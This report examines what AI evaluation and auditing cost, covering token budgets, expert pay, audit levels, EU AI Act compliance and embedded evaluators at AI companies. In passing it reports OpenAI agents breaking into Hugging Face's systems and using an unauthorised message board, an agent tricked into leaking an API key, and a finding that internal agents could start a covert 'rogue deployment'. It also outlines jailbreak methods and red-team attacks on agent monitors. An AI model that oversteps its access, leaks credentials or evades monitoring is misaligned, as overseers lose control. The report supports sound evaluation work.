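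AISI measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a 2-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours. For the best models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. An evaluator who kept the budget fixed to save money would underestimate both what the newest model can do and how fast models are likely to improve.

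Agents use more tokens on tasks that take people longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. This relationship is based only on software and cybersecurity tasks, and individual tasks vary a good deal around it.

A thorough test may still be affordable. Five runs of The Last Ones at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens would use at most 500 million tokens, which would cost $500 at a dollar per million tokens, or $7,500 at Opus 4.1's undiscounted input price. Costs rise when testers combine large token budgets with many tasks, repetitions and models. McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment involved almost 24,000 runs, slightly more than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's first 21,730. If every run had used its full allowance, the experiment would have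 used about 329 billion tokens. At a dollar per million, that would cost $329,000, eight times what the leaderboard spent. The actual cost must have been lower because many runs ended early, but a university department would hesitate to commit the full amount.

More computing power doesn't always help. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most cases. This is compatible with AISI's result, because thinking longer before one answer is different from having room to act, see what happens and try again. But it means a tester can't make up for a poor set-up by buying more tokens.

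A small token budget makes a model look less capable than it is, which helps a company claiming that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack but hurts one claiming that its agent can do an accountant's job. McFadyen and colleagues suggest testing with both large and small budgets, since large ones show what a well-funded attacker could do and small ones show what almost anyone could. Even 50 million tokens may be too few to find a model's limit. All ten models tested on AISI's suite of cyber tasks were still improving when they reached that budget, so their scores are a lower bound on what they can do.

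Evaluators outside government report the same cost pressure. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), larger tests now use so much computing power that good benchmarks of models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

### What an investigation costs

Testers can at least decide in advance how many runs to buy, but investigators who arrive after an accident have to deal with whatever records the system left. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have.

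Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They took no payment from OpenAI. In October METR estimated the cost of API credits (prepaid or donated use of a company's models) for those six days at about $400,000. That is about $22,000 per investigator per day, many times what even a very well-paid researcher earns in a day. The credits probably cost so much because three people could not read the records of so many agents and needed models to do most of the reading.

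METR estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. At the rate of the first six days, two months of credits would cost about $4 million, so the estimate allows for more intensive work, other expenses or both. This is one organisation's estimate for one unusually complicated incident, but $10 million would pay for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's original 21,730 runs 250 times.

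An outsider with $10 million could not have carried out this investigation alone, because the records belonged to OpenAI. Someone with permission to see them but no credits would have had six days to understand 1,200 agents and no practical way to read what they had written. AI companies can provide credits cheaply, because a credit costs them only the computing power behind it. METR already receives free tokens from several of these companies.

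### Falling prices and the cost of early warning

Many of the prices above are for models from 2024 and 2025, and using a model of the same ability has become much cheaper since. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from about 2025, Ben Cottier said that the price of reaching any given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. He also said that the cost of finding out what the best model can do is rising, because models do better the more money people spend on running them.

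The top of that range is probably too high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that the group's earlier data on falling prices left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, and may reflect models trained to do well on the benchmarks. It gives a new, very rough estimate of a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

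Even the slower rate helps anyone who wants to contest an established product. If a test of an agent costs $10,000 today and prices fall fivefold each year, a test of an equally capable agent will cost $2,000 next year and $400 the year after. Someone who wants to know whether a recruitment tool discriminates only needs to test the tool the employer uses, which may well run on a cheap model rather than the most advanced one. Their bill will fall, though, only if the tool's supplier passes on the savings.

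Evaluators who want to warn people about a new danger can't wait for prices to fall. Suppose a model is the first able to carry out a damaging cyberattack, and each attempt costs $50,000 in tokens. Five attempts would cost an evaluator $250,000. If prices fall tenfold in a year, the same five attempts will cost $25,000, but any criminal with $5,000 will be able to attempt the attack. By spending the extra $225,000 to test now, the evaluator gives people a year to prepare. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

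Prices at the frontier do not appear to be falling in the same way. A METR note on measuring agents' abilities cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as earlier levels of performance become cheap. AISI's results suggest this is because newer models' main advantage is that they can solve harder tasks, which need larger budgets. They often solve familiar tasks with fewer tokens. An evaluator with a constant budget could therefore test older abilities more thoroughly each year but learn less about the newest ones.

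Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, doubts that money is the root of the problem. He told Axios that expensive benchmarks, short testing windows and limited access all seem to be "downstream" of the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily. His argument is persuasive for tokens, because the company under test sets their price and could waive it, but less so for MLE-Bench's 1,800 hours of processor time or for the people who have to check the grading model's output.

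## Experts, test material and formal audits

Hiring people to write test questions and judge the answers doesn't get cheaper when token prices fall. It may become more expensive as models improve, because a question helps testers rank models only if some get it wrong. Once every leading model can answer a question, testers need a harder one, which fewer people can write.

### Experts and volunteers

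Esposito and Zhang looked for this scarcity in pay data from micro1, a company that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI systems. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. Those with the scarcest credentials on the hardest tasks earned 35% to 50% more, while routine tasks paid almost no premium. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest. The gap stayed large after they also allowed for the extra time that hard tasks take.

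The data come from one company and show what experts earn, which may be less than an evaluator would pay micro1 for their time. They are still enough for a rough budget. A lawyer who normally earns $200 an hour would earn $270 to $300 on the hardest tasks. If each question took five hours to write and a second lawyer spent two hours checking it, a set of 300 questions would take 2,100 hours and cost up to $630,000. At the lawyers' ordinary wage it would cost $420,000, so most of the cost is their normal pay rather than the premium for hard tasks.

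Esposito and Zhang argue that evaluators cannot save money by hiring more people with less expertise, because even ten thousand of them would mostly write questions that the best models can already answer. The pay data fit this argument but don't test it. Esposito and Zhang also assume that human experts will keep writing the hard questions. An evaluator could instead have a model draft the questions and pay experts only to correct them, but the drafts might miss weaknesses that the model shares with the one being tested. Many claims can also be tested without rare expertise. For example, a tester can check a recruitment tool for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the address.

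Testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks to make sense of a model's score. Paying ten experts $150 an hour to attempt The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 20-hour simulated attack, would cost $30,000. That is at least four times the price of the tokens for five full-length model runs.

Trials with volunteers cost even more. To find out whether a chatbot helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work, testers give one group the chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare how many in each succeed at a harmless task that needs the same skills. If 10% succeed without the chatbot and the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, they need about 200 people in each group. At 40 hours each and $30 an hour, the volunteers' pay comes to $480,000, not including the cost of the laboratory and its supervisors. Detecting a rise to 40% would take only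 about 30 people per group and $72,000 in pay. A large effect is therefore fairly cheap to demonstrate, but a developer needs hundreds of volunteers to rule out a small one. It also needs new volunteers for the next model, because the first ones have learned how to do the task.

### Software flaws and the evaluator's own security

Some test material has a market price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one requiring models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Published flaws are cheaper, but they may appear in a model's training data. Canal said an unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. It would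 lose its value once the software's makers learned of the flaws and published fixes, and until then the software's users would remain exposed.

One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be probing other people's systems. And if the model found nothing, the tester would not know whether it had missed flaws or there were none to find.

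Evaluators who hold secret material or have privileged access to models also attract thieves. METR (2026) described two incidents from that spring. In one, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents through a web application on a personal cloud server. The application's AI-written code had a fault that switched off the login check. An attacker found the site and got an agent to hand over the key to METR's account with an AI company. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, 50% more than METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI used. The AI company had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to alert it and no spending limit on the key. Its staff were also used to heavy traffic from large evaluations.

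In May, hackers began using agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, possibly to gain access to advanced models. METR turned off nearly all of its public services while it worked out the scale of the attack. During the same period, an independent researcher found a bug in METR's transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished results, including some from non-public models. METR saw no evidence that the attackers had found it.

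METR has since hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside security firm and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It also plans to hire a full-time security engineer. Much of this cost is fixed, since a two-person evaluator with access to one unreleased model needs many of the same protections as a larger organisation with access to ten. The key stolen in March worked only on public models. A thief with a key to an unreleased model, or to one without safeguards, could have done far more damage, so evaluators who get the deeper access they ask for also need to spend more on security.

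### What an audit demands at each level

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as its best-known product. An auditor who examines only a public chatbot might correctly find that it is well protected, but miss that the company's own staff use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards. Checking a whole company takes more time and more kinds of expertise, which is the main reason the cost rises from each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to the next.

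| Level | Time | Access | Who carries it out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Partial access to internals; samples of logs; detailed safety documents; staff in several departments | One or more accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
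| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware and short-notice inspections | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get past the safeguards and interview key staff. They can find abilities that standard methods reveal, but may miss those that take more skill to uncover. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results, though a company could still hide an entire system from the auditors.

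AAL-3 auditors would watch major decisions as the company made them and track its use of computing power, which would make a large training run hard to hide. AAL-4 is for a reader who assumes the company will cheat if it can, so auditors would even take apart hardware samples to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need this level of proof to verify an agreement on AI safety.

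They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The estimates for the top two levels look low, since METR expected a rigorous two-month investigation of a single incident to cost more than $10 million, and AAL-4 would involve several teams working all year. The estimates also seem to leave out the time the company's staff would spend finding records and answering questions.

For a developer that spends $100 million training a model, a $1 million audit adds 1% to the cost. A nonprofit would struggle to raise that much, and would still need the company's consent to do the audit.

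### What compliance with the AI Act might cost

Most companies that must show compliance with AI rules are much smaller than the leading developers. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest demands on "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a university place. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of compliance in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission before it proposed the law. They listed the tasks each requirement would create and estimated the hours needed for an average AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The largest items were €10,733 for making the product accurate and robust and €7,764 for human oversight. They expected the total to be about 36% lower by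 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and get better at the rest.

Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000. The biggest expense by far was a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than developing the product, and maintaining it would cost another €71,400 a year. The study's estimates exclude outside legal advice, which it found costs €250 to €1,600 an hour.

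The European Commission used lower figures. A cost table in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements, with further costs each year, and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The board, which vets the Commission's impact assessments, gave one version of this assessment a negative opinion. The Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus another 2–5% for verification.

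In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out that the Commission had excluded some of the costs in its own study, including quality management. According to Wired's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, so counting the cost would be "misleading". That may be true of a medical device maker, but a start-up with its first recruitment tool is much less likely to have one.

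By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that its critics had probably applied the 17% figure to all AI investment, when only about a tenth would be high-risk, and had ignored the work that companies already do. On CEPS's assumptions, the cost would be about €2 billion. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, told Wired that his figure took account of quality management and that the dispute was about how many systems would count as high-risk.

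CEPS has the better argument about the total, but the total is a poor guide to what any one company would pay. The critics also warned that a small business could have to pay up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS objected that this applied only to a company with no quality management system, but did not dispute that such a company could pay that much.

Some of these estimates now look too low. The Commission's table allowed €1,000 to €2,000 a day for an audit of a quality management system, but BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390, so a ten-day assessment would cost €23,900. In 2025 the German AI Association, an industry group, put running costs at €300,000 a year, as The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* reports, though its members have an interest in a high number. The Act lets the suppliers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, assess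 themselves, so not every company will need an outside certificate. Self-assessment makes compliance cheaper, but a rejected job applicant then has only the company's own claim that the tool complies.

### How a fixed bill weighs on small and large firms

A company with ten high-risk products can use one quality management system for all of them. At Renda and colleagues' upper estimate of €330,000, that comes to €33,000 per product, compared with the full €330,000 for a company with one product. At the study's highest figures, set-up and the first year's maintenance would together cost about 40% of annual revenue for a firm that earns €1 million and 0.04% for one that earns €1 billion. The real gap should be smaller, because a large firm needs a more elaborate system. One expert consulted for the study said a firm with 100 employees would pay €80,000 to €160,000.

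Actual bills for financial audits show that smaller companies pay more relative to their revenue. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for companies that sell shares to the public. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. Between those groups, RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows fees falling steadily with size, from 56 cents for companies worth $75 million to $250 million to 25 cents for those just under $1 billion.

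This gap exists even though the smallest companies never had to comply with Section 404(b), which critics of the law often blame for it. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to examine a company's internal controls as well as its accounts. Regulators kept postponing the requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. The $1.14 therefore reflects how heavily audits weigh on small companies even without it.

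GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) measured the extra requirement more directly, by following 98 companies as they grew too large for the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid auditors to help them prepare. One biotechnology company expected its fees to double to $1 million and its internal costs to rise by $400,000. Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* (2025) reports a claim by Ann Wagner, a Republican member of Congress, that the requirement can cost a small company more than $1 million a year. GAO's median suggests that this is a bad case rather than a typical one, although GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies. Audit fees are also only part of the expense. In an older survey, they made up almost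 half of what companies spent on complying with Section 404.

The fixed cost is one reason, and another, according to a study that GAO reviewed, is that large companies could afford better internal controls, which left their auditors with less to test. The same is likely to happen with AI. A developer with good records of its training data and past tests can hand them to an auditor, while a start-up without such records has to reconstruct them while paying the auditor's daily rate.

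### Do exemptions solve the problem?

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from audits. American companies don't need an audit of internal controls if investors hold less than $75 million of their shares, or less than $700 million when annual revenue is below $100 million. Newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion can go without one for up to five years. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits only of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit regardless of the employer's size.

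The AI Act makes compliance easier for small firms without exempting them. Its recent amendments extended this help to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simpler documentation, lighter quality management expectations, lower caps on penalties and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. The amendments also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the underlying obligations have not changed. A small firm will therefore still need a quality management system.

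The European Commission had good reason not to exempt small firms, because a small software company can affect millions of people. Ten people could build a recruitment tool that sifts a million applications a year, so the number of employees is a poor guide to the harm a tool could do. A threshold based on the number of users or decisions would fit the risk better, and it would exempt firms until they are large enough to spread the cost.

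Exempting companies from the full audit can make their claims less reliable, but the evidence is mixed. GAO reports that exempt companies made up 49% of those filing accounts in 2021 and issued 77% of the corrections to earlier accounts. Many of those corrections came from shell companies set up to buy other businesses, which distorted that year's total. Between 2014 and 2016, ordinary exempt companies made serious corrections about as often (2.5% a year) as medium-sized companies that had the full audit (2.7%). The rate was 4% for newer companies with temporary exemptions, though young companies might make more mistakes even with an audit. Auditors also don't always notice problems. In one study of companies that later corrected their accounts, 66% had received a favourable opinion on their internal controls.

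Skipping the audit may also make it more expensive for exempt companies to raise money. Several studies in GAO's review found signs that investors trusted these companies less and demanded a higher return. Similarly, a hospital or bank could insist on outside evidence from an AI start-up even if the law doesn't require it.

### The cost of waiting

A developer may lose more from a delayed release than it pays the auditor. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who contributed to Brundage and colleagues' proposal for audits, argued in June 2026 that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He warned that every week of delay shortens that "narrow window" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was objecting to US government limits on who could use new models, but an audit that delays a release would have the same effect.

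*Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates that OpenAI made about $3 billion in gross profit during GPT-5's four months as its leading model, less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the release. That profit is about $175 million a week. Delaying the release by a week would cost less, because customers would keep paying for the previous model. But even if only a tenth of the profit depended on GPT-5, a week's delay would cost $17.5 million, about 30 times the upper estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

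This gives developers a strong reason to keep outside testing short, even when they can easily afford the fee. It is a weaker reason to oppose testing altogether, because auditors could start during training and follow the model as it develops, as they would at AAL-3. They would then need access to unfinished models and the security to protect them.

Small companies lose less money from a delay but may be less able to survive it. A start-up that spends €100,000 a month and waits three months for a certificate loses €300,000, about as much as a new quality management system costs. Such waits are plausible, since Renda and colleagues found that bodies with the skills to certify AI were in "extremely short supply" and expected high prices in the first years. Lower fees would not help a start-up that is waiting for a qualified auditor.

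## Access, time and legal risk

Unless a developer publishes a model's weights, even evaluators who can afford tokens, experts and security need the developer's permission to examine the model's internals or test it before release. People who test a public product without permission may lose their accounts or face legal threats.

### What each depth of access shows

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out what testers gain from deeper access. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester with black-box access can reword the request thousands of times. If one version works, the safeguard has failed, but if none does, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or would have answered a cleverer request.

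White-box access allows stronger tests. Testers can calculate which changes to a request would push the model furthest towards answering, instead of guessing. They can also briefly train the model on examples of compliant answers, which often removes its refusals, and then check what information it can provide. Casper and colleagues suggested that companies could allow such tests without handing over the weights by running the testers' calculations on the companies' own computers.

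A model's weights don't show how the company trained it or whether the company's own tests went badly. To find out, a tester needs access to the company's documents, data and staff. Casper and colleagues called this "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Try the product as customers use it | Whether a failure comes from the model, its instructions or a filter |
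| Programming interface (API) | Run thousands of prompts automatically | The app's own instructions, filters and alerts |
| API with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Abilities that only further training would bring out |
| White-box access | Search for failures by calculation, retrain the model, inspect its activations | The company's own test results, and how its staff use the model |
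| Embedded evaluator | Read internal records, question staff, follow unreleased models | Anything the company declines to show |

The types of access in the first two rows can give different results, even though they look similar. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about bias and safety to the same OpenAI model through ChatGPT's website and through the API. They asked each question three times in each setting, with and without web search, for a total of 4,812 answers. Without search, the website was slightly less accurate than the API on both sets of questions. Search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points and, on one set, made the website more accurate than the API. The model also often answered questions through one route that it refused through the other.

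The two routes differed in accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points, and the study covered one model, used without logging in, which is too little to discredit API testing in general. The inconsistent refusals are more worrying for anyone who relies on an API test to show that a consumer product is safe. Some promised features, such as the alerts ChatGPT for Teens sends to parents, can't be tested through the API because they exist only in the product.

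### Testing without permission

Encarnación and colleagues collected answers from the website by running automated browser sessions through rotating proxies, which send requests from changing internet addresses. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit extracting its output automatically, so anyone who does this without the company's permission risks losing access.

Companies have banned people who embarrassed them. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's image generator would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney suspended his account, then the new ones he opened to continue testing. It also added a warning to its terms that it would pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money.

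In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. More than 300 people signed a letter in support. Losing an account halfway through a study ends the study, even if nobody sues. To prevent misuse of the protection, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that companies could offer an appeal to anyone they suspend.

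OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety. In October 2024, however, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because it found that the researchers' main complaints, such as account bans, came from the companies' own rules and not from copyright law. A company can therefore remove much of the risk by changing its terms, without new legislation.

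The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further than most companies' terms. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", signatories agree to use qualified outside evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for suitable evaluators and find none. After release, they agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, including its written reasoning and, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

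The Code includes both promises that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but extends them to fewer people. Signatories set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a journalist with an ordinary account can't be sure of protection. The Code also doesn't help someone who suspects a recruitment tool of discrimination, unless the fault lies in a large model that the tool is built on.

### Days instead of weeks

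Evaluators who have permission to test a model before release may not have time to do it properly. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single endpoint, the connection to the unreleased model, and the company limits how much they can use it.

Suppose an endpoint handles 2 million tokens a minute and four evaluators share it equally for five days. Each can use 3.6 billion tokens, enough for about 2,800 agent runs of 1.3 million tokens. That is nearly the 3,000 runs needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000. But if each run needs 50 million tokens, as in the UK AI Security Institute's harder cyber tests, an evaluator can complete only 72, even with ten times the money. If all 72 finish without a failure, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 4%.

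The calculation also assumes that the test works the first time. If the evaluators discover on the third day that their software was cutting runs short, they have two days left to repeat everything. Starting during training would give them more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that a model could already do harm by then inside the company developing it.

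Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator might therefore soften a finding to keep access to the next model, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. There is some evidence that evaluators can criticize a company harshly without losing access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because a small staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence. Anthropic gave METR deeper access that August. But METR is unusually well known, and a smaller evaluator might not feel as safe criticizing a company.

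### Inside the company

Embedded evaluators get the deepest access that AI companies now offer. This access has developed quickly, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. Anthropic shared drafts of its own report, including an unredacted one, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR used.

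Outsiders have also tested defences that customers never encounter. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises, each three weeks long. In one, a METR employee attacked some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In the other, researchers from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new weaknesses that prompting a public chatbot would not have revealed.

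In September, Dario Amodei promised permanent access for outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The terms followed on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

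Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

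Few organisations could qualify for a place. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise in assessing the most advanced models, including knowledge of how such assessments go wrong. Evaluators should also hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting company. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better.

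These arrangements still leave a lot to the company's discretion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### What METR learned and what it could publish

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what this kind of access can achieve. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

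METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it shared more than METR had expected. For example, METR learned when each unreleased model had become available to most employees. Outsiders usually see only launch dates, so they can't tell how long a company has been using a model to help build the next one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

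Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI, but were very unsure about that share.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states these conclusions openly. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

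Readers can still examine the benchmark evidence. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. An outsider with only these figures could believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.

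The private evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed this range much, since METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3. It was more useful for working out why progress sped up, because benchmark scores can't show whether the cause was AI, new staff or more computing power. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power, but readers mostly have to trust its judgement on how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR said they had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

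The access still led to a finding that no outsider could have made. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This challenged Anthropic's published position, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

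However, the redactions are not a fair test of the October terms, because METR had begun the study two months earlier and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The narrower categories in the October terms might have led to fewer redactions, but that depends on how Anthropic interprets them. Details of how a company trains its models, for example, could easily fall under "architecture".

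### Secrecy and the choice of testers

In September more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree. Each evaluator should control its own reports and have the same access as the company's senior risk staff. The company shouldn't own an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make payment depend on its findings. Evaluators should also have protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unflattering conclusions. Companies could redact reports only within a set time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

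Anthropic's terms for METR come close to meeting these conditions on access and publication. Accenture would have to show that it does no other significant business with Anthropic, which may be hard for a consultancy that helps companies deploy AI. The conditions might not have prevented the November redactions, because Anthropic could have argued that its research methods were critical intellectual property.

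The argument for the redactions has some force. If Anthropic has found ways to improve its models twice as fast, publishing them could help its competitors do the same, which would increase the risk METR was studying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on these grounds while accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. Security is also a good reason to limit how many people have access, as the theft of METR's API key in March showed.

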